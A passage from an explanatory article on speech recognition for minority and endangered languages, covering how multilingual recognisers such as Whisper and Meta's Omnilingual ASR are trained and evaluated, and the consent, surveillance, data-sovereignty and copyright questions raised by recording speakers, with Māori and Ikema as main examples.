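# Minority and endangered languages in speech technology: exclusion, surveillance, consent and data ownership

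## How a speech recogniser comes to cover a language

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, called a recogniser, turns recorded speech into text. People use it to caption videos, dictate on a phone and search hours of recorded talk by word. More than 7,000 languages are spoken today, but the recognisers that technology companies sell mostly handle fewer than a hundred of them. Since 2023, a few research systems have covered more than a thousand. Many of the languages they have added are spoken by small or politically weak communities, which have often had little say in how the technology is built or used. A recogniser may help these speakers use a phone or an archive, but it may also help police listen in on them.

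### Minority, endangered and low-resource languages

A minority language has fewer speakers, or less power, than the dominant language of the same state. Catalan is a minority language in Spain, although millions of people speak it and schools teach in it. An endangered language is one that children are ceasing to learn, so it may eventually have no speakers. Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany with at most a few tens of thousands of speakers, is endangered.

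A low-resource language is one with little recorded and transcribed speech available for training, however many people speak it. Central Kurdish has millions of speakers in Iraq and Iran, but the training collection for *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest so far, contains only 9.1 hours of transcribed speech in the language. It contains the same amount in Upper Sorbian. Because the label describes what has been collected, money and effort can change a language's status. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* uses the term more broadly, for languages that are scarce in AI tools and benchmarks as well as in data.

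### From sound to characters

The recognisers of the 1950s could pick out spoken digits or a few scripted words. Modern ones learn from examples, which for a long time had to be recordings paired with transcripts. During training, the model produces a text for each recording, and a program measures how much it differs from the human transcript. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the correct characters slightly more probable. This works very well with thousands of hours of transcribed speech, but it limits the technology to languages that have that much. Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, give this as the reason earlier systems covered so few languages.

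For English, many recordings with matching text already exist because they were made for other purposes. Audiobooks have a printed text, and much television has captions. For most languages, somebody has to find speakers, record them and type out what they say, sometimes after first settling how to spell it. Keren and colleagues observe that researchers have had little reason to do this work, because progress on a small language hardly changes scores on the benchmarks the field uses to rank its models.

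Pre-training loosened the restriction. It is a first training stage on large amounts of untranscribed audio, and it reduces the transcribed speech that the model needs later. Meta, the company behind the two recognisers with the widest trained coverage, used a pre-training method from 2020 named wav2vec 2.0, which works as a guessing game. The model converts a recording into a sequence of short slices, each covering 25 milliseconds and starting 20 milliseconds after the one before. The training program hides some stretches of the sequence. For each hidden slice *t* the model computes a list of numbers, *c_t*, from the sound on either side. It must then pick the true slice, *q_t*, out of a line-up that also contains 100 decoys from other hidden parts of the same recording. Training minimises this quantity:

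loss = −log [ exp(sim(*c_t*, *q_t*)) / Σ exp(sim(*c_t*, *q*)) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers, and the sum runs over all 101 candidates. A model that scores every candidate equally has a loss of log 101, about 4.6. The loss falls as the true slice's score rises relative to the decoys' scores.

Pre-training needs no transcripts. The model learns which sounds recur and which tend to follow which, and much of this carries over between languages, so it helps even a language with only ten hours of transcripts. Pre-training for Omnilingual ASR, the larger of the two Meta systems, used 4.3 million hours of audio. Of these, 3.84 million were in 1,239 identified languages, and the remaining 460,000 had not been sorted by language. To keep the languages with the most audio from dominating, Keren and colleagues sampled each language within each source of audio in proportion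 to the square root of its share, so a language with 10,000 times as much audio as another was sampled only 100 times as often.

Developers then attach a decoder, which turns the model's internal numbers into characters, and train the whole system on recordings paired with transcripts. Omnilingual ASR comes with a choice of two decoders. The simpler one uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For every slice of sound it picks either a character or a blank, and a fixed rule then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks, so that "kk-oom-mt" becomes "kommt". The other is a Transformer, the kind of network inside large language models. It writes one character at a time, based on the sound and the characters already written.

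Both decoders select from 9,812 symbols covering the scripts of all the training languages, and the CTC models quite often output symbols from the wrong script. The Transformer version accepts a code specifying the language and script in advance, which largely prevents this error. The code also helps with languages written in more than one script, such as Urdu.

### Counting the errors

The usual yardstick is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). It divides the total by the number of words actually spoken (N):

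WER = (S + D + I) / N

The character error rate (CER) uses the same formula, with characters instead of words. Both rates can exceed 100%, because a recogniser may insert any number of words that nobody spoke.

Keren and colleagues give a German example that shows how far WER and CER can diverge. The speaker said *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next"). A CTC model trained without any transcribed German wrote *vas comt als nekstes*. Three of the four words are wrong, so the WER is 75%. Of the 22 characters, counting spaces, the model got four wrong and dropped two, so the CER is 6/22, or about 27%. The Transformer model wrote *vas komt als nekstes*, with one fewer character error, which lowers the CER to about 23% but leaves the WER at 75%.

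Neither figure alone shows how usable the transcript is. A German reader can work out the sentence despite the WER, but a computer search for *nächstes* would miss the word despite the lower CER. Papers on large multilingual systems mostly report the CER, which is usually much lower than the WER for the same output. This is reasonable because some scripts put no spaces between words, and some languages pack a whole clause into one long word that a single slip would make wrong. But readers who know only the word error rates of English systems will tend to think the results are better than they are.

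### From 99 languages to 1,600

The table gives the training material and coverage of four well-known systems, from figures in Pratap and colleagues and Keren and colleagues.

| System | Year | Untranscribed audio | Transcribed speech | Languages transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (OpenAI) | 2022 | none | 680,000 hours | 99 |
| USM (Google) | 2023 | 12 million hours | 90,000 hours | about 100 |
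| MMS (Meta) | 2023 | about 500,000 hours | 44,700 hours | 1,107 |
| Omnilingual ASR (Meta) | 2025 | 4.3 million hours | more than 120,000 hours | more than 1,600 |

Whisper learned directly, without pre-training, from web audio that already had some text attached. Keren and colleagues put its training audio at about 5 million hours by 2025, some seven times the original amount, yet the language count was still 99. That is what one would expect if, as Google Research puts it, only a few languages are "well-represented online", because collecting more audio from the web would then mostly add hours in the same languages.

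Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech project (MMS) covered eleven times as many languages as Whisper with about a fifteenth of the transcribed speech. It used recorded readings of the New Testament, which provided matching audio and text in more than a thousand languages. Thanks to pre-training on 1,406 languages, an average of 40 transcribed hours per language was enough to train the recogniser. The project also produced a model that identifies which of 4,017 languages is spoken in a recording. It covers more languages because the task needs only audio with a language label. Meta's software could therefore identify some 2,900 languages that it could not transcribe.

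Meta released Omnilingual ASR on 10 November 2025. It covers at least 1,600 languages, over 500 of which had never had a recogniser. Meta combined public and licensed collections with new recordings, many of them unscripted speech from paid speakers. About a third of the languages still have fewer than ten hours of transcribed speech. The system has open weights, so anyone can download the trained model, run it and alter it. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the versions range from 300 million parameters, for cheap devices, to 7 billion, and the largest needs about 17 gigabytes of graphics memory.

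A model that serves this many languages has to share its parameters among them, so each gets less of the model's capacity. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *MoLGE*, call this the "curse of multilinguality". They group similar languages into clusters and give each cluster its own module inside the model. In tests on 495 languages, this beat an ordinary shared model. For one of its benchmarks, MMS gave every language its own small module. Omnilingual ASR relies more on size, with a pre-trained core of up to 7 billion parameters, compared with 1 billion in MMS.

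Whether Omnilingual ASR is the largest recogniser depends on what counts as covering a language. Pratap and colleagues mention a 2022 system that covers 1,909 languages by mapping the output of a model of eight languages onto the sounds of all the others. It was trained without transcribed speech in nearly all of them. Among recognisers trained on paired speech and text in each language, none larger than Omnilingual ASR seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Meta improved its accuracy in December 2025 but left the coverage at "over 1,600 languages", according to PyPI's *Omnilingual ASR Modeling Library*, the project's software page. Meta then built a translation system for a similar number of languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) presents it as a system that can be chained to the recogniser to turn speech in a small language into text in a large one.

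Commercial products still cover far fewer languages than Omnilingual ASR. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) announced a model for 65 languages on 3 December. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe detects more than 85, according to Engadget's *Google says its latest Gemini transcription model can turn your ramblings into* (2026). Even Meta trained its Muse Voice Transcribe, which came out ten months after its Omnilingual ASR, on just over 70 languages, as Stasimioti reported in *Meta Latest Lab With Real-Time Multilingual Transcription* (2026). *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), which introduces a recogniser for India's languages, finds that general-purpose models "do not support most Indic languages". A speaker of one of the 500 new languages can benefit from Omnilingual ASR if somebody downloads it and builds a tool around it, but the speaker's phone probably works as it did before.

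### Adding a language with a handful of examples

Most recognisers have a fixed list of languages. To add one, engineers must train the model further, which takes computing power that few communities have. Omnilingual ASR includes a version intended to avoid this by transcribing languages that were absent from its training. This is called zero-shot recognition, a slightly misleading name because the user supplies a few recordings with their transcripts.

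An ordinary training example is one recording with its text. For this version, Keren and colleagues at Meta gave the model several such pairs from a single language, followed by another recording from the same language, and trained it to produce the missing text. After enough rounds of this in enough languages, the model learned the general skill of working out from the examples how a language spells its sounds and applying that to the new recording. A user with an unlisted language can then supply a few pairs along with the speech to be transcribed. The model's parameters don't change, because the examples are part of the input, like samples pasted into a chatbot's prompt.

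The German sentence above comes from a test of this version. Given examples, the zero-shot model transcribed *was kommt als nächstes* correctly. Across 32 languages withheld from training, half with plenty of data and half with little, its average CER was 14.4% with ten examples, the most the team tried. The better of the two models that worked without examples averaged 26.3%.

This is a real gain, though the test was easier than real use may be. The examples came from the same dataset as the recording to be transcribed, so they will often have matched it in style and sound quality. German also has close relatives among the training languages, which an isolated language would lack. Keren and colleagues say that zero-shot performance "cannot yet match that of fully trained systems".

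These results are the evidence for a much larger figure. VentureBeat put the system's potential coverage at more than 5,400 languages, "roughly every spoken language with a known script". Meta's own announcement, *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), does not give that figure and promises "usable transcription quality" from a handful of samples. Tests exist for a few dozen languages, and the 5,400 is best read as a count of languages in which somebody could write down the examples.

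### The writing-system rule

Even that count leaves out a good part of the world's languages, because a recogniser produces written text. Keren and colleagues included a language only if people speak it and it has at least one established writing system. "Established" means that the writing is in frequent use, that the speaker community can understand it and, ideally, that a dictionary or grammar describes it. Private note-taking systems and transcriptions in the International Phonetic Alphabet, the linguists' notation for speech sounds, do not qualify.

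The rule shuts out languages that nobody writes, as well as the roughly 150 signed languages in the standard international inventory. Deaf signers need technology that works from video, and Google introduced a model of that sort in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts SL2T, an AI model that's designed to understand sign language* (2026). The rule also puts in doubt the eligibility of many of the 2,586 languages, more than a third of the world's total, for which ScriptSource, a reference site on scripts, has too little information to say how people write them. Some of these surely have a working orthography that no outsider has recorded. During Meta's own data collection, contractors found established writing systems for languages that were not on the original list, and went on to record those languages. The team also gave low priority to languages that UNESCO classes as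 extinct because it saw no viable basis for ASR in them, though a community trying to revive its language from old tapes may disagree.

Zero-shot recognition still needs transcripts for its examples. *Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level* (2026) describes a method that learns from unpaired speech and text, which would spare a community the work of transcription but still requires existing text. Recognisers that produce phonetic symbols, such as the one in *BranchShine* (2026), need no local spelling. Their output works well for linguists but is almost useless to a speaker who wants to send a message.

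Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, points out that some language communities may choose not to develop a writing system, and that tools for spoken-only languages are beginning to emerge. Such a community would have to start writing its language before Omnilingual ASR could cover it, and that would change how the language is used.

### Left out, or included on someone else's terms

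The case for building speech recognisers for small languages starts from the harm of not having them. Without one, recordings of folktales and political speeches in a mostly oral language cannot be searched, and its speakers have no dictation or automatic subtitles. Keren and colleagues add that younger people may gradually shift to whichever language their devices understand. Pratap and colleagues also suspect that narrow coverage contributes to language loss. On this view, a company that declines to build for small languages is making a choice that harms their speakers.

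Including a language can also harm its speakers if they do not set the terms. An outside institution can collect a community's recordings, build something valuable from them and return little, or build something that works against the people it recorded. Keren and colleagues, who argue strongly for coverage, concede that the capabilities they describe could serve "surveillance" and "unwanted moderation". They hope that payment for speakers, local partnerships and open release will give communities control.

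Payment and partnership govern how recordings are collected, but not how the model is used after its release. If the weights are open, a village archive and an interior ministry can use the same recogniser. Anyone with a few transcribed recordings of a new language can also use the zero-shot version to recognise it, whether or not the people recorded consented.

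## Recording speakers and what they consent to

Speech in training sets comes from the web, archives, broadcasts, volunteers and paid speakers. Who agrees, and to what, depends on the source. People whose speech was copied from the web often have not agreed to anything. Paid speakers know they are being recorded, but they usually have no say over what the finished model does.

### Scraping the web

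Developers who scrape the web use a program to download audio and any attached text. Whoever uploaded a video has accepted the hosting site's terms, but the people speaking in it may not have done even that, and some won't know it is online. If the uploader later deletes the video, the developer still has a copy.

The best-known dispute over consent concerns Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand. OpenAI released Whisper on 21 September 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced it, lists 1,381 hours of Māori among 680,000 hours of web audio. Papa Reo, a project that supports the Māori language, responded with a blog post, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, in which Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) described a single model's ability to transcribe many languages as "ground-breaking". But they asked where OpenAI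 had found its Indigenous data and who had given it access. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they also asked who had given OpenAI the right to build a "derived work" from the data and release it as open source.

OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, a 2023 story on Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. The company has apparently never answered the questions in public.

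Others tried to answer in OpenAI's place. In *Māori language governance & removal*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed working with Māori to settle how their data may be used, and retraining Whisper without the language. Another user replied that only OpenAI had the data and could retrain the model, and suggested blocking the language instead. Whisper chooses a language marker before it writes any text, and software can set the probability of the Māori marker to zero, so that Whisper never transcribes in Māori. This would hide the language without removing anything the model had learned from Māori speakers, and anyone with a copy of the open weights could lift the block. A user named mahelona, evidently Keoni Mahelona of Papa Reo, explained that the group was not asking for access to the data. It wanted to know which recordings had gone into the model and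 how OpenAI had obtained them.

The figure of 1,381 hours is uncertain. All of it is listed under translation, meaning audio that software had labelled as Māori, paired with English text. The Whisper paper also lists 8,263 hours of Welsh under translation, but when OpenAI's researchers inspected that audio, they found that most of it was English. The software had mistaken English for Welsh, so English clips with English captions looked like Welsh clips with translations. Some of the Māori audio may have been mislabelled in the same way, but some was almost certainly Māori, because the largest Whisper model had a word error rate of 38.5% on Māori sentences read aloud, against 94.8% for Yoruba and 121% for Shona, and the paper lists no transcripts for any of the three. If OpenAI did not know which clips contained Māori, it could not have asked the speakers for consent, and a speaker today has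 no way to find out whether their voice was included.

OpenAI may have been justified in using public recordings, but not in staying silent about where they came from, since it could have named its main sources without contacting any uploaders. It could argue that the audio was already public, that the model learns patterns from recordings instead of republishing them, and that nobody could write to every uploader. Small languages also have few licensed recordings, so a strict permission rule might have produced a Whisper with good English and no Māori. Peter-Lucas Jones, chief executive of the tribal radio station Te Hiku Media, told Context that it was "concerning" that a non-Māori organisation had released such a tool, but that these tools "can absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages.

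Te Hiku Media also trained Whisper further on its own recordings and got much better transcripts, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a summary of the blog post. It still decided on ethical grounds not to deploy such a model.

### Archives and broadcasts

People in old recordings usually agreed to some use of their speech, but not to its use in training speech models. How much this matters depends on how far the new use departs from the old one. The transcribed speech that Keren and colleagues assembled for Meta's Omnilingual ASR includes debates from the Croatian and Norwegian parliaments, whose members knew that they were speaking for the public record. Training departs further from what an elder agreed to when giving a radio interview thirty years ago.

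Te Hiku Media has many such interviews. Since the 1990s it has broadcast conversations with elders, mainly to let listeners hear how they spoke and to help the region's language recover. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, describes how the station digitised its archive and had language experts transcribe parts of it to train and test a speech recogniser. The most important part of the test uses recordings of four native speakers born before 1930, most of whom can probably no longer be asked whether they consent to this use.

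The station relies instead on the authority of its elders, who gave it the task of building language tools, and the recogniser serves much the same purpose as the interviews did. A family that objects also knows whom to call, whereas speakers whose recordings are held by an outside institution may have nobody to contact. In *Not always about you*, Liu, Hatcher and colleagues (2022) imagine an endangered-language community, "Coyote", whose elders worked for years with a visiting professor. He recorded dozens of hours, then stopped giving copies back. When members of the community want to build a recogniser, they have no recordings to use.

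### Volunteers

Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation project, asks volunteers to record speech that anyone can use to build speech software. Meta paid for an expansion that added more than 170 language communities, and the collection now covers well over 300 languages. The volunteers know more about the purpose of their recordings than people whose speech was taken from online videos or old interviews, but they don't know who will use their speech, because the project publishes the data for everyone.

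Mozilla releases Common Voice in numbered versions. OpenAI tested Whisper on version 9, and Meta trained Omnilingual ASR on version 22. If a volunteer asks Mozilla to delete a recording, the next version can leave it out, but the recording stays in every earlier copy that a company has downloaded.

Volunteers can also give their speech to an organisation that keeps control of it. Te Hiku Media collected nearly 400 hours of transcribed Māori in a community-run campaign. Duncan and colleagues write that the principles of data sovereignty "compel us to use data collected with proper permissions". Te Hiku's volunteers did the same work as Common Voice's, but they gave their recordings to a local station, which has turned down several companies.

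### Paid recordings

Meta commissioned the Omnilingual ASR Corpus to get unscripted speech in languages that other collections had missed. For each of 350 to 400 languages, the plan was to record ten native speakers for an hour each. Vendors and local organisations found and paid the speakers, sometimes in remote places.

To get people talking, Meta supplied more than 1,500 questions, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances. The questions were in English and six other widely spoken languages, and speakers answered in their own. Nobody could have answered them all in an hour, so speakers could skip the ones they disliked. Many wandered off the topic, including one who began by imagining life as a bird and ended by describing the nesting habits of the local species.

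Keren and colleagues told speakers to leave out personal details about themselves or anyone else, such as names, addresses, phone and passport numbers, health, sexual orientation and political affiliation. Typists transcribed the speech of people who weren't comfortable writing their language. Meta then published the recordings and transcripts for anyone to use.

These speakers chose to take part, picked their subjects and got paid, so they had much more control than the people in Whisper's audio. But Keren and colleagues do not describe a consent form or a way to withdraw, and open publication would make full withdrawal impossible anyway.

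The paid corpus is also a very small part of what went into the system, as Meta's own figures show.

| Material for Omnilingual ASR | Hours | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| All audio for pre-training | 4,300,000 | 1,239 identified |
| Transcribed: internal, licensed and partner-programme data | 150,100 | 1,100 |
| Transcribed: public datasets | 15,000 | 200 |
| Transcribed: African Next Voices | 7,200 | 13 |
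| Transcribed: new Common Voice languages | 1,940 | 177 |
| Transcribed: Lanfrica/NaijaVoices | 110 | 11 |
| Transcribed: paid Omnilingual ASR Corpus | 3,350 | 348 |

(The transcribed rows add up to more than the total of 120,710 hours that Keren and colleagues give.)

The paid corpus averages just under ten hours per language and is about 0.08% the size of the pre-training audio. Adding the three projects that Meta helped to fund (African Next Voices, the new Common Voice languages and Lanfrica/NaijaVoices) raises the figure to about 0.3%.

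The paid speakers contributed more than their share of the total hours suggests. Their recordings make up nearly 3% of the transcribed speech, which is scarcer than untranscribed speech, and cover about a fifth of the languages. Still, most of the voices in the system came from elsewhere. Keren and colleagues say that they used the sources available at the time and added "a large-scale internal collection of unlabeled speech", but they don't say where Meta got it. As a rough estimate, if pre-training used all the transcribed speech and the entire half a million hours from Meta's earlier MMS system, the internal collection would have to supply some 3.6 million hours, more than four fifths of the total. Outsiders can't tell who is speaking in it or whether any of those people agreed.

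Meta's account of its paid speakers is therefore accurate, but it covers only a small part of the audio. Papa Reo's questions to OpenAI apply to most of the rest.

### What individual consent assumes

Research ethics usually relies on individual informed consent. A researcher explains a project to a person, who agrees freely and may later withdraw. For speech recordings, this protects people only if they can foresee how the recordings will be used, withdrawing has some effect, nobody can identify them, and the consequences fall mainly on those who agreed.

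It is hard to foresee how recordings will be used, even when everyone means well. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages*, Taguchi, Takubo and Chiang (2026) trained a recogniser for Ikema, a language of about 1,300 mostly elderly speakers in southern Japan. About 70% of their material comes from field recordings made over nearly twenty years. The speakers gave informed consent, but the earliest could not have had this kind of model in mind, because it dates from 2020. They would probably not have minded, since the recogniser helps linguists transcribe the language faster.

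Later uses can also be several steps away from the recording. In *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, Gatere (2026) took an NVIDIA model that another developer had adapted to Kenyan Swahili and adapted it further to Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin. Someone who recorded Swahili sentences thus helped build recognisers for three other languages. This use is harmless and probably welcome, but the next developer could adapt the same model for a purpose the speaker would hate.

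One answer is broad consent, which medical researchers use when they store blood samples for studies that nobody has planned yet. A person can reasonably agree to uses that they can't foresee. But a committee usually decides who gets the samples and for what, and nobody does this for an openly published recording. Even careful researchers can be unclear about how their recordings may be used and shared. Taguchi and colleagues say that their dataset is public, yet their ethics statement limits the recordings to research and documentation and says that any future release will follow consultation with the community. Once people have downloaded the files, they decide whether to keep to that limit.

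#### Whether a model can forget

Deleting a recording from a dataset does not remove its effect on a model that has already learned from it. Training changes the model's parameters in many small steps:

*θ*ₖ₊₁ = *θ*ₖ − *η* ∇*L*(*θ*ₖ, *Bₖ*)

Here *θ*ₖ stands for the parameters at step *k* and *Bₖ* for the batch of recordings used in that step. The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which the model's error on the batch grows fastest, and *η* sets how far the parameters move in the opposite direction. Each step starts from parameters shaped by all the earlier batches. A recording in batch 1,000 therefore affects every later step, and no one can simply subtract its contribution at the end. Pre-training the largest Omnilingual model took a million steps with 17.6 hours of audio in each, or about four passes through the whole collection.

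The reliable way to remove a recording from a model is to retrain the model without it. This is practical for a small model. Taguchi and colleagues trained their best Ikema recogniser in about ten hours on a single graphics processor, starting from an existing pre-trained model, so they could honour a speaker's withdrawal overnight. A company is unlikely to repeat a million steps of pre-training for one person. Approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, alter the finished model instead, but it is hard to check that they have removed everything. No method can remove the recording from copies of an open model that other people have already downloaded.

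An experiment by Keren and colleagues suggests what a whole community could achieve by withdrawing its recordings. To find out how much their newly collected speech helped, they trained a version of Omnilingual ASR without the paid corpus and the new Common Voice languages. On the languages that appeared only in that material, this version had an average character error rate of 47%, compared with 22.6% for the version trained on everything. Although it was trained on no transcripts in these languages, it still got roughly half the characters right because of what it had learned from other languages. A community that withholds its recordings can therefore make a model much worse at transcribing its language, but it can't prevent transcription completely.

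#### Whether a voice is anonymous

Meta's ban on personal details covers what speakers say but not their voices, which people who know them will recognise. Few listeners will know any given speaker of a language with a million speakers, but ten recorded speakers from a community of 200 are one in twenty of its members. A listener who can hear that the speaker is an elderly woman may have only a dozen candidates left, and a neighbour can recognise her in a few seconds. Liu and colleagues mention a language of similar size, Juruna, which has fewer than 300 first-language speakers in Brazil.

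Speakers are harder to anonymize in small datasets. One man is the speaker in much of the Ikema field material and all the dictionary entries. Taguchi and colleagues tagged personal names so that users can remove them, which protects the people he talks about but can't hide his own identity from other Ikema speakers.

Quality checks may reveal speakers' identities before anything is published. For 206 languages, Meta had a second vendor play samples to proficient speakers to check that the recordings were in the right language. The checks found wrong labels in 20 languages. But where a language has only a few hundred speakers, the person checking may well know the person on the recording.

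An honest consent form for a small community would replace the promise of anonymity with a warning that speakers should assume everyone they know will recognise them. Many people would still take part, but some would choose to tell different stories.

#### Whether one speaker can agree for a language

A recogniser trained on ten people more or less works on everyone who speaks as they do. If the police use it to search phone calls, it exposes people who were never asked for consent. Benefits such as subtitles also reach people who were never asked, but they rarely need protection from these.

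Individual consent is a weak protection for a language community because a company needs only a few speakers to agree. If it needs ten speakers of a language with 1,000, it can get them if 1% are willing, even if the other 99% would refuse. The zero-shot version of Omnilingual ASR needs only a handful of examples, which one person can provide.

FLEURS, a widely used set of test recordings, seems to contain four Māori speakers, and Duncan and colleagues judge two of them to have poor pronunciation. They argue that such errors harm the language because anyone can copy the recordings. The four speakers could consent to the use of their own voices, but not on behalf of everyone else who speaks Māori.

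### Asking the community

The collective alternative is free, prior and informed consent, in which a people or community agrees without pressure, before a project begins and with full information. The phrase comes from Indigenous rights, and the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) applies it to matters such as relocation and the taking of cultural property. Jones wants something similar for speech data. He told Context that the communities it came from should decide "whether their data should be used, and for what".

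This would stop a company from recruiting a willing 1%. A community can also negotiate terms that no single speaker could get, such as a say in later uses. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI ethicist, suggests a data cooperative, which would pay communities and speed up research.

Finding someone entitled to consent on behalf of a language's speakers is difficult. Federally recognised tribes in the United States have governments, which can restrict data collection on their reservations. But the speakers of Ikema live in three villages on three islands, and many minority languages have no governing body. Even where institutions exist, it may be unclear whether they can decide for all speakers. Te Hiku Media has the backing of its elders, but it is a regional station, and about 190,000 people can hold a conversation in Māori. Jones says it is up to Māori to decide whether Apple's assistant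 should speak the language, which leaves open how they would decide.

Members of a community also disagree with one another. Hardly any project could start if every member had a veto, but a majority may overrule the people who have most to fear from being understood by a machine. Refusing a project can also harm members, such as a blind speaker who wants dictation but can't have it because a council said no. Another objection is that people's voices are their own, so it seems wrong to forbid them to record themselves. The best reply is that the duty should fall on the company rather than the speaker. People could record whatever they liked, but a company would need both their agreement and the community's before it built and released a model. Nobody would have to take part just because the majority had agreed.

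A tribe's authority ends at the border of its reservation, and Running Wolf warns that data collectors can avoid it by working elsewhere. A company could recruit ten members in a distant city without telling the tribal government. Speakers who have moved away still have a stake in the language and may need the technology more than those at home, but local decisions can easily leave them out.

Consulting hundreds of communities also takes years, and their languages go without a recogniser in the meantime. For scraped audio, consultation is nearly impossible because the developer often doesn't know who is speaking. These objections are much weaker for commissioned recordings. Meta's vendors were already working with local people in 348 languages and could have consulted a council, a school or a radio station, whose answers would have been imperfect but better than none.

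The case for acting quickly is stronger for endangered languages because their speakers are dying, but only the recording is urgent. A community could record its elders now, store the files locally and decide later whether to release them or allow their use in training. It can refuse this year and still agree next year, but nobody can take back an open release.

### Payment and pressure

Recording and transcribing are work, so it is unfair for companies to pay their engineers but not the speakers. Running Wolf points out that companies have no legal duty to compensate communities for their data or give them access to it, so many communities have received nothing.

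Keren and colleagues caution that payment "should not be seen as a panacea". They say that some communities may prefer to volunteer and that others may feel financial pressure to contribute. They did not observe such pressure, but this is only mildly reassuring, because vendors and local organisations recruited the speakers, and someone who needs the money has little reason to complain to the person paying them.

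Talking for an hour about friendship or birds seems to pose little danger to the individual speaker, and refusing to pay poor people because they need the money seems unlikely to protect them. The greater worry is for the community, because only a few people are paid while everyone who speaks the language bears the risk. Payment also doesn't give speakers control over the research. Liu and colleagues describe an older style of fieldwork in which linguists paid speakers but designed and ran the research alone. Some linguists have since moved to projects that community members help to design.

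Companies can also offer help instead of money. Liu and colleagues explore this in their thought experiment, which includes two communities larger than Coyote. "Elephant" has about ten million first-language speakers and government support, and "Ocelot" has about 500,000 speakers and a professor they trust. The maker of a popular language-learning app offers to work with both. In return, the company wants to own Ocelot's language data and to have Elephant's made public.

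Elephant agrees and Ocelot wants to think about it. Coyote, which has only a handful of fluent speakers, refuses because outside researchers have treated it badly and a government once tried to wipe out its language. It then does the work itself. Elders record without pay, at a pace that lets them rest, and one student who learned the language as an adult leads the technical side. After five years they have about 16 hours of transcribed speech, only six of them purely in their own language, whereas Elephant had collected 60 hours in under a year.

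The case is invented, but one of its authors is from the Karuk, an Indigenous people of California, and the case draws on the history of such communities. It shows how much a community's freedom to refuse depends on having an alternative. Elephant could have turned the company down and continued with public money, whereas for Coyote, refusing meant years of slow work while its last fluent speakers grew older.

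Meta invites members of the public to contribute to language technology through its Language Technology Partner Program and gives them technical workshops. Some participants have shared datasets that were used in Omnilingual ASR. Context reports that many Native American communities refuse to work with a handful of large corporations. A community that wants a company's help could ask for engineering support while keeping ownership of its recordings. A company that wants only a working speech recogniser would have little reason to insist on owning them.

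## Who owns and controls recordings and the models built from them

Suppose a tribal radio station in New Zealand recorded an elder in 1995 telling the story of how her village got its name. The station kept the tape and later put the interview online. In 2026 a company downloads it, along with thousands of others, and trains a speech recogniser on them. The question of who owns the elder's words could refer to the recording, her voice as information about her, the language she speaks or the recogniser, and a different party controls each of these.

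| What someone may own or control | Who holds it in this example | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the recording | The radio station | Allow or forbid copying, with exceptions, until the copyright expires |
| Rights in personal data | The elder, while she is alive | Find out how the company uses her voice, object, and sometimes have the recording deleted |
| A claim over the language | Her tribe, or Māori as a people | Appeal to a treaty or declaration, and seldom win in court |
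| The trained model | The company | Run, sell, alter, publish or withhold it |

These people may want different things. The elder might be delighted that speech technology works in her language while her tribe objects, and the station could license the tape without asking either of them. The company has the strongest position in practice, because the model is on its computers and everyone else would have to take action against it.

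### Copyright in the recording

Copyright in a sound recording usually belongs to whoever arranged the recording. New Zealand's Copyright Act 1994 and Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 apply this test, so when a radio station records an elder, the station, not the elder, owns the copyright. When a linguist records people in the field, the owner is normally the linguist or the university. A researcher can therefore lawfully refuse to give a community copies of its own elders' speech.

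The elder may have rights of her own. Under both Acts, an original story gains copyright as soon as someone records it, and that copyright belongs to the person who composed the words. Her way of telling the story may qualify, but the plot probably won't, since it has no known author and is much older than she is. Many countries also give performers some control over recordings of their performances. The 1996 WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty counts people who perform "expressions of folklore" as performers.

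Copyright law gives the tribe no rights in a recording, because copyright requires an identifiable author or producer. Copyright also expires, in most countries fifty to seventy years after the recording is made or released, but a family's interest in an ancestor's voice may last much longer.

Whether the station can use its copyright to stop the company depends largely on where the training takes place. Several legal systems have an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has two. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine any material they can lawfully access for scientific research, and copyright owners can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine such material unless the owner has expressly reserved the right, which for online material means a machine-readable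 notice. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research, while Japan's also covers commercial training unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. American courts decide case by case whether training is "fair use", and in June 2025 two federal judges in California found that it was in disputes over books. New Zealand's Act has had no specific exception for data mining.

Only the copyright owner can use the European opt-out, so it may suit a record company but protects the elder on the tape poorly. If the station never added a notice, a company may train on the interview though the elder, her family and her tribe all object. Even with a notice, a European university could still use the interview for research.

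Te Hiku Media (2022) points out in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* that anyone who uploads material to Google's services grants Google the right to make derivative works from it, which may include training models. Te Hiku built its own platform partly for this reason. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Keoni Mahelona (2022) of Te Hiku encourages others to start a radio station but advises them not to store their data on "free" platforms such as YouTube and Facebook.

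### A voice as personal data

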